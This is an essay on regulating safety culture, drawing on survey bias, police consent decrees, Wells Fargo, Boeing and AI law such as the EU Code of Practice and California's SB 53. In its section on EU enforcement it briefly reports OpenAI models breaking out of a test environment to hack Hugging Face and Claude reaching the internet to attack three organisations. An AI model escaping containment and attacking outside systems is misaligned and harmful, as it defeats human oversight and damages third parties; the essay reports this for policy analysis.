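One survey did pick up a serious problem in time. In 2016 staff of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, took a survey about their own agency. *The Safety Culture of the Regulator* (McBride, 2021) quotes the survey's main finding, that senior leaders' response to industry pressure was central to problems such as a lack of trust. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, and congressional investigators later found that the agency's managers had gone against their own technical experts to support Boeing's business interests. Such a warning is easy to pick out afterwards, though, and nobody has counted the agencies that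 had equally worrying surveys but no disaster.

### The people who don't answer

The EU's AI code also treats surveys about speaking up as an indicator, but people who are afraid to raise a problem may be afraid to answer the survey. Boeing employees who distrusted the anonymity of a reporting channel, for example, had little reason to trust a questionnaire.

Even with a high response rate and honest answers, a survey can overstate how many staff feel free to speak if those who don't are less likely to reply. Suppose a company has 200 staff, of whom 160 feel free to speak and 40 do not. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second reply, the company receives 144 and 16 responses, an overall response rate of 80%. People who feel free to speak then make up 90% of respondents but only 80% of staff.

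Suppose a share *p* of staff feel free to speak. If they answer a survey at rate *a* and other staff answer at rate *b*, the survey will show a share of *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). This equals *p* only if both groups are equally likely to answer.

A regulator who sees only the replies can still work out how far the survey result might be from the true figure. If all 40 missing people felt afraid, the true figure would be 72%, and if none did, it would be 92%. The range widens as fewer people answer. In the nuclear survey, 48% of those invited responded. At that response rate, a result of 90% would be compatible with any true figure from 43% to 95%.

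The bias is likely to be greatest where people are most afraid, so a survey may not even rank the worst firms last. In a second company of 200, perhaps only half the staff feel free to speak. If 90% of them answer the survey but only 10% of the rest dare to, the survey will again show that 90% feel free to speak. The only sign of a problem is the response rate, which has dropped to 50%.

### When the score has consequences

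Measuring culture by survey assumes that people answer honestly. If a low score could bring a fine, managers would have a reason to coach their staff, and staff might protect the company to keep their own jobs. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

The nearest evidence in this research is about injury reporting. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit which suggested that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If frightened workers hide injuries, some of the worst workplaces will have misleadingly good records, and surveys compared with those records will look less accurate than they are.

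A penalty could punish a company for improving. If the first company convinced its frightened staff that the survey was anonymous, 90% of both groups might answer. Its score would then fall from 90% to 80%, although nobody had become less comfortable.

Rising scores are also hard to interpret. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* reports surveys of manufacturing employees a year apart, at the start of a safety programme and afterwards. The correlation between changes in scores and changes in behaviour was 0.56, which is sizeable but wasn't statistically significant. A regulator couldn't safely reward a firm for raising its score without also checking how people worked, though the study doesn't show that scores are useless.

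Defenders of culture assessment can reply that it may be worth doing even if it doesn't support a penalty. Evidence too weak to justify a fine may still justify questioning the board, which can then correct any misunderstanding by the examiners. Hailwood recommends assessing culture at firms that need direction, to make them aware of the problem. For firms that respond only to force, he would have inspectors rely on defects in the safety management system or missing technical measures, which are definite enough to support enforcement. Steven Maijoor, the Dutch central bank's chair of supervision, is also wary of concentrating too much on culture. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he stresses behaviour and how governance affects it.

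This is a good argument, but a conversation with a regulator can always have consequences. Directors who talk to the Dutch examiners know that a red verdict may follow. The central bank says people often tell its interviewers more than they intended, but it can't know how many kept something back. Its examiners also need considerable skill, and McBride suggests that regulators consider a formal qualification for people who assess safety culture.

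A regulator can still use a low survey score, or a sudden drop in the number of responses, to decide where to send inspectors. Inspecting a firm less because its score was high would be much riskier, since the second company scored 90% even though half its staff were afraid to speak. Inspectors can check how managers treated the last people who raised a concern, and act on any retaliation whatever the survey showed.

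## Whether change lasts after the pressure ends

A regulator that can't measure a firm's assumptions can still test them indirectly, by easing the pressure and watching whether people keep to the new way of working. They may do so only out of habit, and managers may behave well because they fear the regulator will return. A real change of outlook can also fade years later, as newcomers replace the people who shared it. But if conduct slips back as soon as the pressure ends, the new way of working probably never became part of the culture.

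Some of the longest records come from American police departments, several of which spent years under outside supervision and have figures on what their officers did afterwards. Unlike firms, these departments are public bodies without competitors.

### Police departments after the monitors left

A 1994 law allows the US Department of Justice to sue a police department that systematically violates people's rights. Most cities settle. Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, explains that the settlement typically requires the department to update its policies, retrain officers and build systems to hold them accountable. A settlement that a court approves and can enforce is called a consent decree. An independent monitor often checks progress, and supervision ends once the department has complied with the terms, typically at a rate of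 95%, for at least two years.

Studies of misconduct under these settlements are fairly encouraging. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) estimated that the settlements reduced civil rights lawsuits across 23 places by roughly a quarter to a third. Stone and colleagues (2009), whom Chanin cites, credited the Los Angeles decree with reducing the use of force and improving public opinion of the police.

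In *Policing the Police*, Devi and Fryer (2020) found that crime generally fell after federal investigations, except in five cities where the investigation followed a notorious police killing. They estimated that those cities had almost 900 extra murders over two years, and thought the most likely reason was that officers had sharply reduced their contact with the public. Fewer complaints can therefore mean that officers are treating people better or that they are doing less.

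Chanin studied what happened to police departments after their monitors left. Of the 24 departments that came under formal reform between 1994 and 2008, 11 had met their terms, but only Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati were able and willing to share their figures.

Pittsburgh's decree ran from 1997 to 2002. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research group, surveyed the department soon afterwards and found it still using its new training and its system for spotting officers with problems. Vera's researchers concluded that the decree had "dramatically changed the culture" of the force. But their survey showed that officers strongly resented the process and that hardly any thought it had improved their work.

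The researchers had looked too early. Residents made an average of 556 allegations of misconduct a year under the decree and 822 a year in the six years after it ended. Officers used force about 1,030 times a year from 2003 to 2005 and about 1,430 times a year from 2006 to 2012, even though crime was falling. Yet the department disciplined fewer officers.

The timing suggests that the chief mattered more than the decree. Robert McNeilly, who carried out the reforms and believed in them, stayed until January 2006, more than three years after federal supervision ended. The incoming mayor replaced him and didn't accept his offer to discuss the decree. A later mayor replaced five of the seven members of the city's independent review board after it tried to investigate how the police had handled protests in 2009. Pittsburgh's officers seem to have behaved differently when their chief insisted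 on it, much as the British grocery managers did when they were closely monitored.

Cincinnati did much better. Federal supervision lasted from 2002 to 2007, and officers' use of force fell by 46% between 2002 and 2012 while crime stayed fairly stable. Complaints kept falling after the monitor left, even though residents could now complain by phone or email rather than having to visit a police station. The city's complaints authority investigated 36% fewer allegations of excessive force in 2012 than in 2006.

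Cincinnati had also signed a second agreement, with community groups and the local police union, which required new approaches to crime and community relations. These groups were still in the city after the federal monitor left. The chief, Thomas Streicher, also stayed until 2011. Either could explain why the reforms lasted. Cincinnati was also one of Devi and Fryer's five cities, so federal intervention may have increased homicides and other crime there in the early years.

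The evidence from Washington is mixed. Allegations of misconduct rose from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009, the first full year without supervision. The settlement had made it easier to complain, but Chanin doubts that this explains a rise so many years later. Over the same period, recorded use of force fell sharply. The city also paid less in lawsuits over force, excluding those from two large protests early in the decade. The police chief said the reforms had become "part of our daily operations", yet authorities arrested more than 90 of the city's officers between 2009 and 2012.

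Chanin draws no conclusions about causes. There were few figures from before the reforms, and Washington changed how it counted uses of force. The departments that shared their records may also have had less to hide than the eight that didn't.

Court-ordered reforms have weakened elsewhere too. Chanin cites research showing that American schools became more segregated again in the decades when judges were ending their supervision of school districts. Suicide prevention and teaching in Arizona's juvenile prisons deteriorated after federal oversight ended in 2007.

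### When the supervisor leaves first

In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop its cases against Minneapolis and Louisville, where police had killed George Floyd and Breonna Taylor five years earlier. Both cities had agreed to consent decrees, but no court had yet approved them. The department also closed investigations of several other police forces and retracted its findings against them.

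These withdrawals can't show whether reform lasts, because federal supervision of the two cities had never begun. Minneapolis must still carry out a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, and a state court can enforce it. If the city's police improve while comparable police departments without such an agreement don't, that would suggest a state can replace a federal supervisor.

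The withdrawals may weaken the threat of supervision more than they harm these two cities. Law360's *Trump DOJ's Shift Threatens To Upend Police Reform* reports that Democratic administrations tend to support consent decrees and Republican ones to reject them. A police chief who dislikes a decree therefore has a reason to do the minimum and wait for an election. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of penalties has the same weakness. According to a commentary in Inquest, though, many people on the left as well as the right think that ending the federal police cases would do little harm.

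### What the Federal Reserve certified at Wells Fargo

Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened accounts and credit cards that customers hadn't asked for, because managers had set them sales quotas. The bank's directors blamed an aggressive sales programme and a decentralised structure, according to JD Supra. The scandal became public in 2016 and has cost the bank more than $5 billion in penalties and compensation.

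In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. The Federal Reserve had never imposed such a penalty before. According to its *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without managing its risks effectively, so serious problems didn't reach the directors. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them within the year.

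The order dealt with structure. It gave Wells Fargo 60 days to submit plans for making its board more effective and for managing risk, and required outside reviewers to confirm by the end of September 2018 that the bank had carried them out. Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018) adds that the bank had to create "separate and independent reporting lines", much like those Hopkins recommends for safety managers.

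The limit stayed in place until June 2025, nearly seven years after that first deadline. By one measure, it cost the bank about $39 billion in profits, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth*. A bank can pay a fine and carry on, as the parents in Haifa did, but a limit on growth costs it more each month the problem remains.

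The Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) records that the bank had met the conditions for governance and risk management, but doesn't mention culture. The Federal Reserve ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after two outside reviews and a finding that the bank's improvements had made its risk programme effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

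Fortune (2024) quotes a Citigroup analyst who called the end of an earlier order "positive proof" that managers were making the right decisions to fix the bank's culture. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which ended the order, had said only that the bank's soundness and compliance no longer required the order.

Michael Barr (2025), a governor of the Fed, credited Wells Fargo's managers, its board and strict supervision in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, and said that "all three will need to continue". If he is right, the bank's good conduct would not yet last without strict supervision. A year later, Barr warned that regulators had begun to weaken bank supervision in general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Barr Warns of Risks Tied to Looser Wall Street Bank Rules* (2026).

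Even before the limit ended, critics thought the bank hadn't changed. NABET-CWA's *Wells Fargo Workers Raise Alarm on Toxic Sales Culture in New Report* describes a union report that found high-pressure selling was returning, based on employee surveys, internal documents and customer complaints. The union was trying to recruit the bank's staff, so it had an interest in finding problems, and workers at fewer than 30 of more than 4,000 branches had voted to join it. But if the report was accurate, the old sales culture was returning while the bank was still under the heaviest penalty in American banking.

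In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats in June 2025, Representative Maxine Waters and Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Fed to break the bank up instead. They cited charges by the securities regulator and accusations that the bank had tolerated fraud on the payment service Zelle. The consumer regulator that made the Zelle accusations had dropped its case that March, after the change of administration. These matters differ from the fake accounts, so they are evidence of continuing trouble with compliance but not of a return to the original misconduct.

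National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that Wells Fargo had one public enforcement action still in force in March 2026, a 2024 agreement on anti-money-laundering controls. By then, regulators had lifted all 12 orders imposed on the bank in the 2010s, most of them after President Trump returned to office. Seven ended in less than five months of 2025. Wells Fargo had been working on these problems for years, so it may have earned its release, but more lenient regulators could also explain why so many orders ended close together.

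By the end of 2025 the bank had grown to $2.08 trillion. Its managers had put growth first when the trouble started, so the next few years will test the reforms harder than the last seven did. Eighteen months without the limit is too short to tell whether the reforms will last, because Pittsburgh's police also looked reformed at that stage.

### Boeing's promises

In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked manufacturers about safety management systems, and Boeing replied that it expected the benefits of a formal one to be "small". In 2015, to settle several enforcement cases, Boeing pledged to adopt one throughout its activities. The system was still under development when two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA accepted the version for commercial aircraft in 2020. In *Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing with FAA's Independent Expert Panel*, Senator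 Maria Cantwell concluded that Boeing and the FAA still needed effective systems "not in name—but in reality".

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the MAX's flight-control software. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to strengthen its programme for preventing fraud. The Justice Department would drop the charge if Boeing kept to the terms for three years. It didn't appoint an independent monitor, so it relied largely on Boeing's own reports.

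On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel covering an unused exit flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

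Seven weeks after the accident, the panel of outside experts that Congress had ordered published its conclusions in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations, based on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel worked between March 2023 and February 2024, almost entirely while the 2021 agreement was in force, so any weakness it found was not a relapse after the pressure ended.

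Boeing's safety management system matched international standards on paper, but many employees didn't know what it was for or what part they played in it. Boeing tracked how many people had completed the training but not whether they had understood it. The company had also moved the engineers who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf into a separate reporting structure, to protect them from pressure. The panel thought this was an improvement, but some of these engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Managers could still punish the engineers through their pay or their ranking for layoffs.

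Boeing had changed its written procedures far more than its rewards. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus in 2022. Schein would expect rewards to shape the culture more than written procedures do.

Employees in every kind of job doubted that the new system would last, and after the 2015 pledge they had reason to. Such doubts can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect a programme to disappear will put little effort into it. The panel recommended that both Boeing and outsiders keep reviewing the system. It also found that the training had become more practical each year and that a scheme in which employees taught the system to their colleagues was working well.

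More than 1,000 Boeing employees perform checks on the FAA's behalf, but after the crashes the FAA's own inspectors took over issuing the final certificate for every new 737 MAX. After the panel blew off, the agency also limited production of the MAX to 38 a month, which made delay expensive for Boeing, as the limit on growth had for Wells Fargo.

The FAA has since eased both restrictions in steps. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency, and in October it raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month. CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* reports that the chief executive was cautious about raising the rate to 52. In October 2026 the agency approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, years later than Boeing had planned, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). *Boeing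 clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that a new assembly line was added to Boeing's production certificate in November, but that Boeing must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production.

This gradual approach is better than ending all supervision on a single date, because the FAA can see how the factory copes with each increase before it allows the next. It also means nobody can yet say how Boeing would behave without close supervision.

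### Why some changes lasted longer

The length of supervision doesn't explain the differences among the police departments. Pittsburgh and Cincinnati each had about five years, and Washington, with seven, had mixed results. Severity is harder to judge, because police monitoring and $39 billion in lost profits can't be measured on the same scale. The limits on growth and production held managers' attention for years. The 2021 settlement cost Boeing a large sum, but most of it was fixed at the start, and the company's factory was still losing track of bolts when the settlement period ended.

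New leaders helped only if they wanted the reform. Wells Fargo replaced much of its board and in 2019 hired an outside chief executive, who saw the work through. Boeing replaced its chief executive after the crashes, but four years later the panel found that the message hadn't reached much of the workforce. In Pittsburgh, a new chief seems to have undone what the old one built. A regulator therefore takes a risk if it releases a firm shortly before the chief executive retires, and could reasonably wait to see what the successor does.

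Who oversaw the police afterwards also mattered. Cincinnati had a complaints authority and community groups with a stake in the agreement, while Pittsburgh's mayor was able to replace most of the review board. Washington also had an independent complaints office, so such oversight doesn't guarantee that change will last, but the office's figures at least let outsiders see that something might be going wrong.

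Regulators place firms and police departments under orders after a scandal, when conduct is at or near its worst, so some improvement would probably follow even without an order. These organisations may also be unusually hard to reform. If so, an ordinary firm might sustain its improvements longer than Pittsburgh did. Supervisors also generally release those that have met their terms, so a study of what happens after release leaves out the 13 of the 24 police departments that hadn't yet met theirs when Chanin chose his cases.

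## What AI law asks of company culture

Pittsburgh's police, Wells Fargo and Boeing came under close supervision only after something had gone badly wrong. The European Union addressed the culture of AI companies at an earlier stage. Signatories to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to "promote a healthy risk culture". The AI laws of California and New York don't mention culture, though California's requires some of the same practices as the Code.

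### A voluntary code and a binding law

Companies can use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not mention culture.

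Independent experts wrote the code to fill in the details. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission. One that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The experts who led work on the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

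The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Commission has told companies that stay out to expect more scrutiny, Euronews (2025) reported.

Because the code is voluntary, the Commission can't fine a signatory for having an unhealthy risk culture. It would have to show that the company had failed in a duty under the Act, such as reducing a risk. A signatory that neglected its culture could still lose the ability to use the code as proof of compliance. Norway put culture into a binding clause, but its regulator never based an order on it, so whether a culture provision is binding or voluntary may make little practical difference.

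### Who answers for the risk

Two measures on structure come before the one on culture. A company that suitably assigns all four responsibilities described in Measure 8.1 is presumed to have met that measure.

1. Oversight: a committee of the board, or an independent council, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
2. Ownership: the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
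3. Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks how this is going, and must not also run research or products.
4. Assurance: someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole system is adequate.

Suppose the head of product wants to release a model before the safety tests are finished. The head of product owns the risk, but the chief risk officer has no stake in the launch and can object more easily. If the company releases the model anyway, the auditor can find the objection in the records and the board committee can ask who overruled it. This arrangement resembles the separate reporting line that Hopkins recommends for safety managers and the maps of responsibility that British banks must draw up. But none of the four descriptions gives the chief risk officer the power to stop the release.

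Measure 8.2 requires the board to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters a good deal in an AI company because safety tests compete for chips with training new models and serving customers. The code requires resources "appropriate" to the risk but sets no amounts. An outsider could still learn something by comparing the computing time the safety team requested with what it received.

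### The seven indicators

Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate steps so that the people assigned responsibilities under Measure 8.1 take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. This group is narrower than the "everyone" in Norway's first clause, though some of the measure's seven indicators cover all staff.

| Indicator | What it touches | What an outsider could verify | How a firm could satisfy it on paper |
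|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the firm's safety framework to staff | Conduct | That leaders sent the message, but not whether staff believed it | The chief executive emails everyone a link |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Conduct | Partly, by tracing one decision through minutes and interviews | Every meeting ends with "any objections?" |
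| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Structure | Mostly, from pay rules, reporting lines and promotions | Safety staff get a new boss, but the old one still influences their pay |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Perception | The questions, response rate and results, but not what the missing people think | The firm surveys staff just after training them |
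| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the firm acts on reports | Conduct | Largely, by following a sample of reports to their outcome | The firm counts trivial reports and closes each with a standard reply |
| The firm tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Structure | Fully | An annual email is all it takes |
| The firm does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | Conduct | With difficulty, case by case | The firm bans retaliation and records another reason for each dismissal |

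The annual notice is the easiest of the seven to verify but the weakest evidence of culture, because a company could send it to staff who would never dare to use the policy.

The code lists these indicators as "examples" and joins them with "and/or", so a company might argue that a speech and an annual email are enough. This wording is looser than that of Measure 8.2, which sets four kinds of resource as a minimum. But the chapter's opening principles also require everyone to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Commission could reasonably reply that an email about a policy nobody trusts doesn't serve that purpose.

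The use of reporting channels is probably the most informative indicator, because the code also expects companies to act on the reports. Suppose an engineer reports that a supposedly sealed test environment has an open connection to the internet. An official could find out who read the report, how long the connection stayed open, and what anyone told the engineer afterwards. The official would learn more from ten such reports than from the total number filed that year, though in a small team the details might identify someone who had reported anonymously.

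Officials could examine open challenge in a similar way. The Dutch central bank's method of tracing one important decision would work well for the release of a new model. Signatories agree elsewhere in the chapter to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and to share that information on request with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, so the office could start with the company's own records.

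The survey indicator is easier to manipulate. Two of its three parts concern what staff know, which a company can improve with an hour's training. The third concerns how comfortable they feel, and the most frightened may not answer. The code doesn't set a minimum response rate or require an outsider to run the survey. It also gives companies more reason to seek a good result than an honest one, because a company that discovers its staff are frightened has found a problem worth fixing but can't cite the survey as evidence of a healthy culture.

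The indicator on retaliation covers people who give information to the authorities, but it doesn't mention employees who raise a concern with a manager, as many Boeing workers preferred to do. A company that punished such employees would probably fall short on open challenge, but no indicator mentions that punishment directly.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and gave another reason, which she denies. They are campaigning for stronger protection, but they rightly note that colleagues who can't tell why she lost her job may decide to keep quiet. They add that in 2024 a departing OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly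 $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A contract like that can silence people without anyone breaking a policy against retaliation.

The experts who led the drafting knew the code left gaps here and recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. The AI Office now has an online tool where people who work with AI companies can report possible violations confidentially. EU whistleblower law applies separately from the code.

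### What the companies have written

Each signatory must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. The framework must describe who is responsible for what, but it doesn't have to cover culture. Companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. Their public answers to Measure 8.3 therefore contain little detail and deal mostly with reporting channels and retaliation.

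Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously, protection from retaliation, and a route for taking reports to the board. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 referred employees to a separate policy on raising concerns. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 pointed to the company's existing reporting channels, with the option of anonymity.

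All three documents are older than the final code, so it would be wrong to credit the code with these promises, although drafts were already circulating. Some Norwegian oil companies likewise said the culture clause had added weight to plans they already had. The promises also concern structure, and don't show how many people have used the channels or whether those people would use them again.

### What Brussels has enforced

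The duties on advanced models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. If these fail, it can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have the model withdrawn, an escalation that resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

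The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55. By then, two of those companies had disclosed serious incidents. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

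Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered issues such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models, but she didn't mention culture. Later questions came closer to it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a request for details of how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents. A company's response to bad news is good evidence of its culture, especially if officials can compare what it promised with what its engineers now do.

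Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case will face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If the exemption applies, the Commission could question how a company treats a finished model but might have much less say over how it behaves while building one. That would be an awkward limit for a rule on culture, because the same engineers do both kinds of work and will probably bring their habits from testing to a product launch.

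The AI Office also has few staff. Those who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. The office supervises so few companies that a small team could still trace a handful of reports at each one, but that would take time away from testing models.

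### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

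SB 53 turns several of the EU's examples into duties. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, tell each person monthly what it is doing about their report, and brief its directors and officers at least quarterly. The monthly update is a small requirement supported by good evidence, since managers at the safer Australian mines also told workers what came of their complaints. The law forbids retaliation against covered employees who report to a manager as well as to the authorities, whichever they choose, which closes the gap in the EU's list. If a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

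The main weakness is that the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The title is too strong, because covered employees gain real rights, but these safety specialists are also the staff a company most expects to raise concerns.

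Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the rules on frameworks and incident reports, and these are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Companies could come to see a fine that small as a price, as the parents in Haifa did.

An outsider can compare a company's published framework with what the company does. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute was about the framework's wording, and nobody had to judge the company's culture. But a company that can be penalised for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones, and it can easily leave out promises about culture.

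Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. California has already influenced New York, where the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no whistleblower protection of its own.

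New York's law also creates an office for AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. An attorney general mostly deals with a company when it may have broken the law, but a supervisor talks to the same firms year after year, so it is better placed to notice that a safety team has lost influence.

### Evaluators inside the company

Members of Congress proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI in late 2026, and none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would leave testing to independent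 verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The regulator could also require companies to keep specified levels of human oversight over their research. An outline of the bill included safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. One of its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, said that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

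These would be embedded evaluators, members of an outside body who work inside a firm with almost as much access as an employee and report on its safety. Under the draft they would test models, but they would almost inevitably learn about the company too. An evaluator who asks for another week of tests will find out whether the safety team can get it, and who complains. The General Electric engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant were useful to the regulator in much the same way.

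The draft has only one Republican backer. It would let the commerce secretary halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The White House's AI task force has moved faster, giving frontier AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If developers can choose their own auditors, some may look for a lenient one, as Norwegian shipowners did.

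## How far the evidence carries over to AI firms

The evidence on whether regulators can change a safety culture comes from nuclear power, offshore oil, shipping, mining, healthcare, banking and policing. Frontier AI developers are younger than most organisations in these fields and compete harder. They employ people with strong views on risk, know far more about their technology than any regulator does, and have no long record of accidents to learn from.

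### Where AI firms differ

American nuclear companies could lend INPO their staff to inspect one another's plants partly because the companies seldom competed for the same customers. AI developers compete for customers, researchers and chips, and an engineer inspecting a rival might learn how to train a better model. An AI version of INPO would probably have to recruit its inspectors from outside these firms.

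Competition also limits how careful managers at AI firms can be, as it did on Norway's passenger boats. The counties there could impose the same rules on every bidder, but a national AI regulator can bind only the companies within its reach, and American developers also worry about Chinese rivals. The case for binding all competitors is therefore at least as strong in AI as in shipping, but binding them is harder.

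OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and founders still run both. Schein traced a young organisation's culture mainly to its founders, so a regulator who acts now may have fewer old habits to undo than the NRC found at Peach Bottom, and fewer people to convince. But these companies have grown by releasing better models quickly, and Schein argued that a group comes to take for granted whatever has worked, so they may already take quick releases for granted. Google and Meta are much older and larger, so the research on big companies with many subcultures probably fits them better.

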